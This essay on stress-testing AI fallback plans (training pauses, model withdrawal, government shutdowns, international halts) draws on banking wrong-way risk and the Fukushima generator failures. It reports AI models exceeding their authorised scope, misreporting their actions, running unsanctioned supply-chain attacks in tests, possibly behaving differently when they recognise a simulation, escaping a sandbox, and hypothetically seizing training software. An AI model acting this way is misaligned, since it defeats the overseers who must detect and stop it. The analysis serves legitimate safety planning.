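# Stress-testing AI fallback plans inside the failure scenarios that would activate them

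## Why a backup plan has to be judged in the situation that calls for it

An AI fallback plan is what a developer or government intends to do if its main safety plan fails. Examples include pausing a model's training, withdrawing a model from customers, shutting systems down by government order, and halting the most advanced development across many countries. Stress-testing a fallback means estimating whether it would work in the circumstances that make it necessary. Those circumstances tend to differ from the ones in which people write the plan, and that difference can determine whether the plan works. A company that could comfortably pause in an ordinary month may be unable to do so when its model gets out of control. Sometimes, though, only an emergency makes a pause possible.

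### A developer that would pause

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the limits on what it may do without asking. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without permission, used external tools where that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

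A hypothetical developer has a policy of pausing training if it cannot keep its newest model within its authorised scope. Some customers already use that model, a stronger version is in training, and tests begin to show the model exceeding that scope. The policy calls for a pause, but the developer may find pausing harder now than at any earlier time, for at least three reasons.

A rival is probably close behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On those figures, a three-month pause could use up a company's whole lead. The developer also cannot see what its rivals are doing. OpenAI has said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories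 follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A competitor willing to match a pause would likewise have to take it on trust. A commentator's blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it says it postponed, or will see the day the run begins.

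Customers may also make a pause harder to carry out. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. OpenAI was trying to fix what it calls model laziness, or stopping before a task is finished, and found it hard to make the model more persistent without also making it overreach. If this is true of other models, customers will often be most reluctant to lose the models that most need holding back. A training pause would delay the fixed version those customers are waiting for, and a pause that also covered running the model would cut off their service.

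Finally, the evidence is open to dispute. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* also reports that the institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced its behaviour. The institute still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions. A head of safety and a head of sales could disagree in good faith about whether that result justified a pause.

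### Terms, and how they come apart

The *primary plan* is the safety plan in force, here the training and controls that keep the model within its scope. The *fallback* is the pause. *Need* is the event that the primary plan has failed or is about to fail. The *trigger* is the observable condition that should start the fallback, such as a rate of out-of-scope actions above a fixed level in testing. *Activation* is the decision to carry out the fallback and its first execution. In this case, the chief executive gives the order and engineers stop the run. *Feasibility* is the event that the fallback, once activated, happens in time and has its intended effect.

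A fallback plan may not be triggered when it is needed, and a trigger doesn't guarantee that the plan will be activated in time. A model that misreports its own actions can go beyond its scope while its test scores show no problem, so nothing triggers the plan. The plan can also be triggered unnecessarily, if a model misbehaves in a simulation but the safeguards around the deployed version would have stopped it. Even when the trigger is justified, executives may delay activation while they wait for a second round of tests. By the time they activate the plan, an agent may have already reached systems outside the developer's control.

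Feasibility also depends on what the pause is for. A rival that carries on can defeat a pause meant to give safety research time to catch up with the whole field. If the pause is meant to contain one model, the rival's progress puts the developer that pauses at a disadvantage but doesn't make the pause ineffective. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That may be plenty of time to repair a monitoring system but far too little to solve an open research problem, so anyone judging the pause has to state its intended effect first.

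The relevant measure of a fallback plan is its *conditional feasibility*, the probability that it is feasible given that it is needed. Its *average feasibility* is the probability that it is feasible across all futures, most of which may never call for it. Real pauses can mislead us about conditional feasibility. Anthropic put off training its next model in November 2026, but *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident, or credible concern of one, had prompted the decision. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic can slow down when it chooses the timing, but much weaker evidence that it could do so when a model's failure forces it to.

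### Wrong-way and right-way risk

Banks face this problem with contracts whose value depends on the other party's ability to pay. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, which protects the holder if the share price falls. Suppose a company sells a bank put options on its own shares at a fixed price of 100. While the shares trade at 110, the company is healthy and owes the bank nothing. If the shares collapse to 10, the company owes the bank 90 per share, but whatever drove the price down has probably damaged its ability to pay. A bank that judged this protection by the company's average chance of default would overvalue it, because the company owes the bank money only when its shares have fallen below 100, and default is more likely then.

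*Wrong-way risk* is the finance term for a dependence that weakens protection when its holder needs it. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), part of the international standards for bank supervision, distinguishes between specific and general wrong-way risk. Specific wrong-way risk arises when the nature of a transaction makes the amount at stake with a particular counterparty (the other party to the contract) rise with that counterparty's probability of default, as with the put option. General wrong-way risk arises when the default probability of counterparties rises with market-wide risk factors. For example, if a bank agrees to pay a fixed interest rate and receive a floating one, a rise in rates across the economy increases what the counterparty owes the bank, and the higher payments make its default more likely.

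AI fallbacks can have either form. A developer that relies on its newest model to monitor that model's own shutdown has specific wrong-way risk, since the fallback depends on the component whose failure would trigger it. Competition is closer to the general form. A tight race tempts companies to shorten their safety work, which makes failure more likely, and it also means they would all lose more by pausing. The race is a *common cause*, a single factor that both creates the need for the fallback and disables it. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can remove the first dependence by redesigning the shutdown, for example with human monitors, but no company can end a race alone.

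*Right-way risk* is the opposite, where the need for protection makes it stronger. A company that sells call options on its own shares gives the holder the right to buy them at a fixed price. It owes something only when the shares have risen, which is also when the company is more likely to be financially healthy. In AI, people hope that an accident would similarly create the will to act.

There is some evidence that alarm over an AI incident leads to action. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one of two things that convinced him the industry must slow down. But he adds that the incident is easy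 to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. In the talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj, a safety researcher with a background in ecology, describes meeting people who almost hope for a disaster as the only way to make others understand the risks. Having watched the world respond to climate disasters, Maharaj doubts that this would work. The comparison is only suggestive, since investigators can trace an AI incident to a company far more easily than a flood to an emitter, but it is still a reason not to assume that alarm will lead to action.

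### The main fallbacks

A developer can pause without anyone else's consent by stopping training, and sometimes testing and internal use, of its strongest models until it has met some safety condition. The situation that calls for a pause could make pausing harder, because dangerous behaviour may first appear in the most capable models, when a lead over competitors is most valuable. It could also make pausing easier, by giving staff and investors a concrete reason to accept what the developer would lose.

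Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. These statements need not conflict, because the second applies only to Anthropic, and only if its beliefs change. But the promise's value depends on how likely Anthropic is to recognize that it could not build AI safely and to be able to stop. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects either condition to hold.

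Switching to an older or weaker model keeps a service running while the provider takes the suspect model offline. One proposal would have regulators require providers of widely deployed AI to maintain such safe fallback systems, much as hospitals must have backup power. The argument is that providers left to themselves will prepare too little, because they lose revenue in a shutdown while society bears most of the damage from a catastrophe.

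Suppose a company uses an AI model to watch for cyberattacks, and the provider receives credible reports that copies of the model are colluding to launch one. The provider notifies its customers, routes their requests to the previous model with instructions reformatted to suit it, and tightens its own checks for misuse. The company puts human security experts on call. Both parties have worked out and tested these measures in advance. But unlike a hospital's backup generator, which starts because the mains supply has failed, this plan requires somebody to switch off a system that may still appear to work. For many uses, it is also unclear what the substitute should be. Maharaj argues that off switches do not work in practice without human backups, because the economic pressure against using them is too great. The emergency could make the plan less feasible by leaving customers to face a strong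 attacker with a weaker defender, but it could also make the plan more feasible if customers who have seen the misbehaviour become willing to accept a poorer service.

A government-ordered shutdown takes the decision away from the developer. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei has proposed that regulators be able to block commercial releases and internal training or deployment when they judge the risk unacceptable. But a shutdown order only affects machines whose operators obey it. If the emergency is that a model has copied itself elsewhere, part of the problem is already beyond the order's reach. On the other hand, visible harm could give officials public support and legal grounds for a shutdown that they lacked before the emergency.

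A verified international halt is the most demanding of the four. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. To make cheating detectable, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

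Scher and colleagues believe that the halt would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will to adopt it does not exist. A frightening event might create that will, but by then chips may have spread, and better algorithms may have made small, unmonitored training runs dangerous. The agreement could therefore no longer be verifiable by the time it became politically possible, so they want the measures prepared before leaders mobilise.

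### Finding the direction

Whether the situation that calls for a fallback makes it easier or harder to carry out is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can differ between scenarios for the same fallback. For example, a public breach that embarrasses a developer may make a pause easier, while a slow loss of control that produces no incident gives nobody a reason to act, even though the need may be greater.

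To test a fallback, the team first states the primary plan, the fallback and its intended effect, then writes down the trigger and everything that activation and execution require. Next, it assumes the fallback has failed and collects reasons why. It builds a few severe scenarios from those reasons and sets a pass mark before anyone sees a result. The people who would make the real decision work through the scenarios, while operators drill the steps they can safely carry out and check the results against the record of real activations. Forecasters and subject experts then use this evidence to estimate the joint probability that the fallback will be needed and feasible, since separate estimates would hide the dependence between need and feasibility. Finally, the team compares the result with the pass mark, changes whatever fell short, and runs the test again.

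## The probability to estimate: whether the fallback works when it is needed

Consider 100 equally likely futures for the developer that plans to pause training if its model exceeds its authorised scope. In 20 of them the primary plan fails, so the developer needs the pause. In 70 of them a pause would work if the developer ordered one. These totals don't determine how often a pause would work when it is needed, because the 70 could include all of those 20 or none. The table gives one possible split, with invented numbers.

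| | Pause would work | Pause would not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| No need | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The pause would work in 6 of the 20 futures with need, so its conditional feasibility is 0.3, even though its average feasibility is 0.7. As a formula:

P(F|N) = P(N and F) / P(N) = 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3

The numerator is the joint probability that the developer needs the pause and the pause would work. Dividing by P(N) restricts the calculation to the top row. The bottom row covers whether a pause would have worked if the developer had ordered one when nothing was wrong. Much of the available evidence, including Anthropic's postponed training run, comes from that row.

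Average feasibility combines the two rows in proportion to their size:

P(F) = P(N) × P(F|N) + P(not N) × P(F|not N)

In the table, this is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.7. When need is rare, the first term is close to zero. Suppose the probability of need is 0.02, and a pause would work in 80% of the futures without need. Average feasibility is then about 0.80 if the pause would work in 90% of the futures with need, and about 0.79 if it would work in only 10% of them. A team that looked only at the average could hardly tell a fallback that usually works in an emergency from one that usually fails.

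People can also agree on P(F|N) while disagreeing about P(N). One executive may put the chance of needing a pause at 1% and another at 30%, yet both may accept that a pause would work in three out of ten cases where it is needed. They would still disagree about how much to spend on improving the plan for it.

### What separate estimates can establish

Suppose a developer has estimated P(N) and P(F) separately and knows nothing about how they are related. The joint probability can't be larger than either of them. It also can't be so small that the futures with need and the futures with a feasible fallback add up to more than all the futures there are. Together, these limits give

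max(0, P(N) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(N and F) ≤ min(P(N), P(F))

With P(N) = 0.2 and P(F) = 0.7, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, so conditional feasibility can be anywhere from 0 to 1. A pause would fail in 30 of the 100 futures, and those 30 could include all 20 futures in which one is needed.

| Relation between need and feasibility | Need, and the pause works | Feasibility given need | Need, and the pause fails |
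|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest possible wrong-way risk | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Strongest possible right-way risk | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the probability that both the primary plan and the fallback fail. It ranges from 0 to 0.2 even though the two original estimates stay the same. Anyone who uses 0.7 as the chance that the pause will work in an emergency has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the two plans fail independently.

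A high enough average does give some assurance. If P(F) is 0.9, a pause would fail in only 10 of the 100 futures. Even if all 10 are among the 20 with need, a pause would work in the other 10, so conditional feasibility is at least 0.5. In general, P(F|N) is at least 1 − P(not F)/P(N), which is above zero only if infeasibility is rarer than need. This condition is harder to meet when need is rare. If the probability of need is 0.02, average feasibility must be at least 0.99 to guarantee even a 50% chance of success in an emergency. A figure that high would be hard to support with evidence for an AI fallback that few people have ever used.

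The developer therefore has to estimate the dependence itself. Breaking the problem into steps makes this easier, and a later section covers how to get the numbers from experts.

### From failure to a working fallback

A fallback protects the developer only if the trigger fires in time, someone decides to act, the staff carry out the action, and the action works. Call these events T, D, C and W. The probability that all of them happen when there is need is

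P(T|N) × P(D|N,T) × P(C|N,T,D) × P(W|N,T,D,C)

Every factor after the first is conditional on the steps before it as well as on need. The developer should estimate how often executives would approve a pause after their model had started to exceed its scope and the tests had revealed it, not how often they approve pauses in general.

A three-link version might treat carrying out the pause and its effect as one link. Suppose the trigger fires in time in 80% of the cases where the pause is needed. When it does, executives order the pause 60% of the time, and a pause ordered in those circumstances works 50% of the time. The chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. Feasibility, as defined earlier, assumes activation, so it corresponds only to the last factor. A team that reported 0.5 as the chance of protection would leave out the cases where nobody orders the pause or the order comes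 too late.

Out of 100 cases of need, a missed trigger causes 20 failures, the decision causes 32, and the pause itself causes 24. Although the decision causes the most failures, fixing it completely would raise the chance of success only from 0.24 to 0.40, because half of the extra pauses would fail. A pause that always worked once ordered would raise it to 0.48. Even a chain without an obviously weak link can be unreliable, since four links that each have a 0.8 chance of working give an overall chance of about 0.41.

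Multiplying averages for the separate links can mislead in the same way as P(F) does. Suppose half of all failures are easy to see, and in those the trigger fires with probability 0.9 and executives act with probability 0.9. In the other half, which are hard to see, both probabilities are 0.1. Averaged over all failures, each link has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying them gives 0.25. The correct figure is 0.41, because the failures that set off the trigger are mostly the ones executives would act on. The dependence between the links raises the overall probability here, but in a hard-to-see failure there is only a 1% chance that the trigger fires and executives act.

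The opposite can also happen. A trigger based on serious harm may fire reliably and convince everyone, but only after the model has spread beyond the developer's control. The first two links would then look strong, but the third would be weak because satisfying the first two meant waiting for serious harm.

### Feasibility after the delay

A fallback that would have worked on Monday may be useless by Friday, so its feasibility depends on time. The function f(t) gives the probability that the fallback works if the developer starts it t days after the need arises. The relevant t is the time the developer takes to detect the problem and make a decision.

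Suppose withdrawing a model would contain it with probability 0.8 if the developer acted at once, and this probability halves every four days as the model gains access to more outside systems. The probability falls to 0.4 if detection takes four days, and to 0.2 if executives then wait four more days for a second round of tests. An exercise that starts with the order to withdraw the model would give an estimate close to 0.8, about four times too high, because it leaves out those eight days of delay.

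The probability that a fallback works is found by multiplying the probability of each possible delay by the probability that the fallback works after that delay, then adding up the results. The average delay is not enough to calculate this, particularly where the fallback has a deadline. Suppose withdrawal works with probability 0.9 in the first week and never after that, and the developer is equally likely to act after two days or after ten. The average delay is six days, which is inside the deadline, but the chance of success is 0.45.

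Nuclear engineers make a similar calculation for a plant that has lost its outside power. A standby generator that runs for ten hours before failing gives the grid ten more hours to recover than one that fails immediately, but a simple model would treat both as immediate failures. The risk assessment handbook of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes models that combine the times at which generators might fail with the chance that outside power has not returned by then.

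The handbook also addresses how long a backup must last. In these models, equipment usually has to run for 24 hours, and the NRC keeps that figure even for earthquakes and high winds that might demand much longer, provided the plant has reached a safe and stable state. An AI pause may be unable to reach such a state within a day. If safety researchers need three months to repair a model's training and competitive pressure ends the pause after two weeks, the pause was not feasible for its purpose, even though it started in time.

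Feasibility can also rise with time. For an international halt, f(t) could start near zero, rise as political will grows, and then fall as verification gets harder. In that case, detecting the problem sooner helps only if governments can also agree sooner.

### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers who add a second backup usually hope that the two will rarely fail together. If two standby generators each fail to start 2% of the times they are needed, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or once in 2,500 occasions.

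But the two generators may use the same fuel, follow the same maintenance procedure or stand in the same basement. The beta-factor model, a standard tool of reliability engineering, handles this by splitting each generator's failure probability Q into an independent part and a shared part:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every generator in the group. If β is 0.1, the independent part is 0.018 and the shared part is 0.002. The probability that both fail is then approximately

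0.018² + 0.002 = 0.0023

The probability that both generators fail, 0.0023, is almost six times what it would be if their failures were independent, and the shared cause accounts for about 86% of it. If the second generator is the fallback for the first, its average feasibility is 0.98. Once the first has failed, the chance that the second also fails is 0.0023 divided by 0.02, or roughly 0.12, so the chance that it works is about 0.88. The backup is therefore about six times as likely to fail when it is needed as it is on average, even though shared causes produce only a tenth of all failures.

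A third identical generator would hardly help. With β at 0.1, it would reduce the probability of losing all power only from 0.0023 to 0.0020, because a shared cause that disables the first two would also disable the third. If failures were independent, it would reduce the probability from 0.0004 to 0.000008. An AI developer faces the same limit if its fallback measures (a pause, a return to an older model and a complete shutdown) all depend on one executive's approval and one team of engineers. Adding a fourth measure would help less than giving a second team the authority and access to carry out one of the existing three.

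The model is too simple to represent an event that disables two generators out of three, because it covers only single failures and failures of the whole group. US plant operators have therefore mostly replaced it, according to the NRC, which uses the alpha-factor model instead. The alpha factors are the shares of recorded failure events that involved exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. If 100 recorded events in groups of three generators included 95 failures of one, 3 of two and 2 of all three, the alpha factors would be 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

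The beta factor is still common elsewhere, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat attribute to its inclusion in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The NRC handbook recommends considering it when information about shared failures is scarce, as it is for AI fallbacks. There are no records from which to calculate β for a training pause, so any value is a judgement, and a careful team would repeat the calculation with several values.

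### Fukushima Daiichi

Records of ordinary failures can also lead analysts to underestimate the risk of an extraordinary one. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021, the NRC found that only 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. As an interim measure, the NRC instructs analysts in its handbook to reduce their estimates of shared failures between units to a tenth of the usual value. But in 2011, a single event disabled backup generators across all six units of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan.

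The three reactors in operation shut down automatically when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March. Their fuel still needed cooling, which relied on electricity from outside the station, and the earthquake cut off that supply. Shaking had damaged insulators and other parts of the external power supplies at many plants, according to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan. According to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) by TEPCO, the station's operator, the emergency diesel generators started and supplied the power needed to keep the reactors safe. Then the tsunami set off by the earthquake flooded many of the power panels and stopped the generators, except at Unit 6. Tokai University (2025) reports that 11 generators stopped and one, at Unit 6, survived.

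The trigger fired, activation was immediate and the generators started. Only the last link in the chain failed. The NRA, Japan's nuclear regulator, estimates that one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems stopped working at about 15:36, roughly 50 minutes after the earthquake. A test that ended once the generators were running would have counted as a success.

The cause of that failure is disputed. A parliamentary commission argued that the tsunami was not responsible, partly because the generator stopped a minute or two before its twin. The NRA investigated the site and found it hardly plausible that the earthquake had tripped the circuit breaker. If the commission was right and the shaking did the damage, the earthquake disabled the generator directly rather than through the flood. In either case, the earthquake also created the need for the generator.

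TEPCO had designed its emergency cooling equipment to be redundant, diverse and independent, so that it could withstand a single failure. If each generator had an independent 2% chance of failing, as in the example above, the probability of losing 11 together would be about 2 × 10<sup>-19</sup>. That figure does not apply here, because the same flood reached all 11. TEPCO had put the maximum tsunami height at 5.4 to 6.1 metres above its reference level, but the water reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres around Units 1 to 4. Gil, in *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), adds that the generator room was lower and closer to sea level than those of other Japanese plants.

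Gil reports that the flood also reached some of the batteries meant to take over from the generators, as well as the systems that would have shown operators what was happening inside the reactors. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), operators had little indication of the state of the plant and could not control it, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO had some warning. In 2002 a government research body said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the offshore trench. The company made trial calculations on that basis in 2008, but its managers decided to keep the existing assessment method and refer the question to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. TEPCO points out that the 2011 earthquake was larger than this theory predicted, which is a reasonable defence against the charge of ignoring a precise forecast. But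 nobody needed to predict the height of the wave to see that a large offshore earthquake could both cut the power lines and flood a low-lying generator room.

It would not have been enough to ask how often the generators would work after a loss of outside power, either. In most places, most such losses have nothing to do with tsunamis, and standby generators cope with them. The generators could therefore have had a high success rate across all power cuts and almost no chance of working after a large offshore earthquake. An AI developer can make the same mistake by averaging over every reason it might need a pause. It might need one after a failed test in a quiet month or after a model escapes, and a good record in the first case is little evidence that the pause would work in the second.

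### How banks allow for the dependence

Banks have had to account for this problem in their rules for calculating how much capital to hold. A bank's *exposure* to a trading partner is what it stands to lose if the partner defaults, so the bank needs to estimate its exposure in the scenarios where the partner does default.

In the earlier example, a company sells put options on its own shares to a bank at a fixed price of 100. Suppose that over the next year the shares have a 5% chance of collapsing to 10 and otherwise stay above 100. The bank's expected exposure is 0.05 × 90 = 4.50 per share. Suppose also that the company has a 4% chance of defaulting, and that the shares collapse in three-quarters of the cases where it defaults. Given default, the expected exposure is 0.75 × 90 = 67.50 per share, fifteen times as much. If the bank recovers nothing after a default, its expected loss is 0.04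 × 67.50 = 2.70 per share. Multiplying the average exposure by the chance of default would give an estimate of only 0.18.

The international rules use a multiplier for ordinary cases. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models method for counterparty credit risk*, a bank multiplies its estimated average expected exposure over the coming year by a factor called alpha, normally 1.4. Supervisors can require a higher alpha from banks with particularly high general wrong-way risk. A bank may also seek permission to calculate its own alpha, subject to a minimum of 1.2. It does this by simulating market movements and defaults together and working out how much capital it would need. To measure how much the average leaves out, it divides this by the capital it would need if every exposure were a fixed loan equal to the average.

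A factor of 1.4 would be far too small for the put options, since it would raise the exposure only from 4.50 to 6.30. Under a separate Basel Committee rule, a bank that has identified specific wrong-way risk must value the contract as if the company whose shares are involved had already defaulted, provided that company and the trading partner are legally connected. If default made the shares worthless, the exposure on each put option would be 100.

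These rules did not prevent large errors. Archegos Capital Management was a heavily indebted investment firm with most of its holdings in a few technology stocks. When those stocks fell sharply, banks demanded more collateral than Archegos could provide, and it defaulted. The fall in the stocks increased what Archegos owed and left it unable to pay.

The Basel Committee's *Final guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024) are meant to correct long-standing weaknesses in how banks manage these risks. *Counterparty credit risk* (2026), the Committee's consolidated text, calls on banks to measure future exposure to a trading partner "conditional upon its default". It warns that banks often calculate the usual measures without allowing for general wrong-way risk. For Archegos, the forecast exposure was less than a tenth of the eventual losses. One firm was more than $1 billion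 short of collateral when its model had projected no shortfall. The forecasts were too low partly because of wrong-way risk and partly because they underestimated how far prices would fall as banks sold such large holdings. The Basel Committee now wants banks to test for situations in which their protections don't work as intended, especially when a trading partner defaults.

An AI developer could imitate the multiplier by reducing the average feasibility of its pause by a fixed proportion. But it would have no record of past emergencies to base the proportion on, and a standard reduction would be far too small wherever the dependence is as strong as it is for the put options. The rule for specific wrong-way risk is easier to adapt because it assumes the failure and then recalculates. For a developer whose newest model monitors its own shutdown, this means assuming that the model's reports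 are false and checking whether staff could still stop the model. If they could not, the shutdown has almost no chance of working in that scenario, however reliable it has been in tests where the model behaved as intended.

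## Writing down the trigger and what the fallback requires

Nobody can estimate how often "we would pause" would work in an emergency, because the phrase leaves out most of what would have to happen. According to BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan*, a plan should answer "who does what, when, how and why?" A fallback plan needs to specify who decides, on what evidence and how quickly; what stops and for how long; and who else has to comply.

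The developer that plans to pause if its model exceeds its authorised scope could replace its one-line policy with this:

> Every week, the testing team runs the newest model on 500 tasks. If the model goes beyond its scope in more than 2% of them, or the team cannot finish within five days, the head of safety orders a pause within 24 hours. Engineers then have 12 hours to stop the training run and all internal use of the model, and to move customers to the previous model. The pause ends when an outside evaluator finds a rate below 0.5% on new tasks. If that takes more than 90 days, the board votes on whether to continue.

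The numbers are invented, and people at the developer would probably disagree about each of them. Without a written policy, they would have the same disagreements during an incident, with less time to settle them.

A fallback plan can easily be vague about what stops. Anthropic's November 2026 delay halted the general release of new advanced models and postponed the start of the next model's training by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company could do both while its staff kept using its strongest existing model, so neither step would help if that model were the problem. A plan that covers a whole industry needs different details. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers build AI above a specified capability level within a given jurisdiction,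 so anyone who proposes it must specify both.

Who has to comply with a fallback plan depends on the plan's purpose. To contain one model, the developer needs its engineers and any cloud company that runs the model to cooperate. To slow the whole field, it needs its rivals to cooperate, and an agreement with them could break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this risk.

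### Making the trigger testable

A trigger is testable if two people with the same data would agree on whether it has fired. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how hard this is. In version 3.0, Anthropic set one threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In its notes on later versions, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Researchers could become twice as productive without capabilities improving twice as fast, for example if they ran short of computing power. Five weeks later, Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. In July, it revised the threshold again to exclude cases where progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower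 without AI tools.

A numerical trigger also needs enough data. Suppose the developer's model exceeds its scope in 4% of tasks, twice the 2% limit. With 500 tasks, the trigger would miss this about 1% of the time. With only 50 tasks, the trigger would fire only if the model exceeded its scope at least twice, so it would miss the problem 40% of the time. It would also fire about 9% of the time for a model whose true rate was an acceptable 1%. These figures assume that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, and running more tasks wouldn't correct the error if it doesn't.

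The people who apply the trigger may also have reasons not to want it met. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this problem in Anthropic's earlier policy. Reaching a capability threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. An outside evaluator who runs the tests would have less reason to avoid that conclusion.

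### Evidence of danger and missing evidence of safety

The developer's policy contains two kinds of trigger. The first, a rate above 2%, requires evidence of danger, so the developer carries on until someone finds a problem. The second applies when a team can't finish its tests and so hasn't produced evidence of safety. The developer then stops unless someone can show that going on is safe.

A trigger based on missing evidence catches more hidden failures, but it also fires more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose the developer needs a pause in 20 of 100 futures, and the two triggers behave as follows.

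| Trigger | Fires when there is need | Fires when there is no need | Share of alarms with need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 75% |
| Missing evidence of safety | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 36% |

If executives act on 80% of the first trigger's alarms, they order a pause in about 10 of the 20 futures that need one. If frequent false alarms lead them to act on only half of the alarms from the second, more sensitive trigger, they order a pause in 9 of them. The second trigger gives better protection only if executives act on more than 53% of its alarms.

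A developer can keep the second trigger credible by attaching it to a less disruptive action. Missing evidence of safety could prevent the developer from starting its next training run or release, while evidence of danger would stop work already under way. Anthropic took a middle course in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic did not pause, but it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had previously committed to do for models of that strength.

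Someone also has to decide when evidence of safety is good enough. Version 3.0 often calls for a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, and leaves the final judgement to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks third parties should eventually decide.

### Assumption-based planning

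Once the fallback is written down, the team can look for the assumptions behind it. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a method for this called assumption-based planning. An assumption is *load-bearing* if its failure would require substantial changes to the plan. It is *vulnerable* if a plausible event during the plan's lifetime would make it false. Planners concentrate on assumptions that are both. For each, they choose *signposts*, observable signs that the assumption is becoming more or less secure; *shaping actions*, which help keep it true; and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

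The developer's pause depends on the assumption that customers can manage with the previous model for up to 90 days. This assumption is load-bearing because executives would come under heavy pressure to restore the new model if customers couldn't cope, and it is vulnerable because customers may rebuild their products around the new model's abilities. One signpost would be the share of customers whose software no longer works with the previous model. Keeping the two models compatible would be a shaping action. As a hedge, the developer could agree in advance which essential services would keep limited access under human supervision.

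A fallback needs a stricter test of vulnerability than Dewar's definition. For each assumption, the team should ask whether it would still be true if the primary plan had failed. Engineers' ability to end a training run might reasonably seem secure because almost nothing would prevent it in an ordinary year, but the developer might need the pause because the model has taken control of the software that manages the run.

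### Vermeer's last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the most extreme fallbacks. The RAND paper considers an AI system outside human control that has spread or is likely to spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer selects three responses that could have global reach and the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. They are an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would hunt or obstruct the rogue system.

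The pulse would be viable only if four assumptions held: it would damage enough of the electronics the AI depends on, there would be enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them, the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's ability to survive and keep fighting, and other nuclear powers would refrain from massive retaliation. Vermeer considers the first assumption highly uncertain because buildings shield much of the equipment inside them and nobody could find out the real effect without setting off a pulse.

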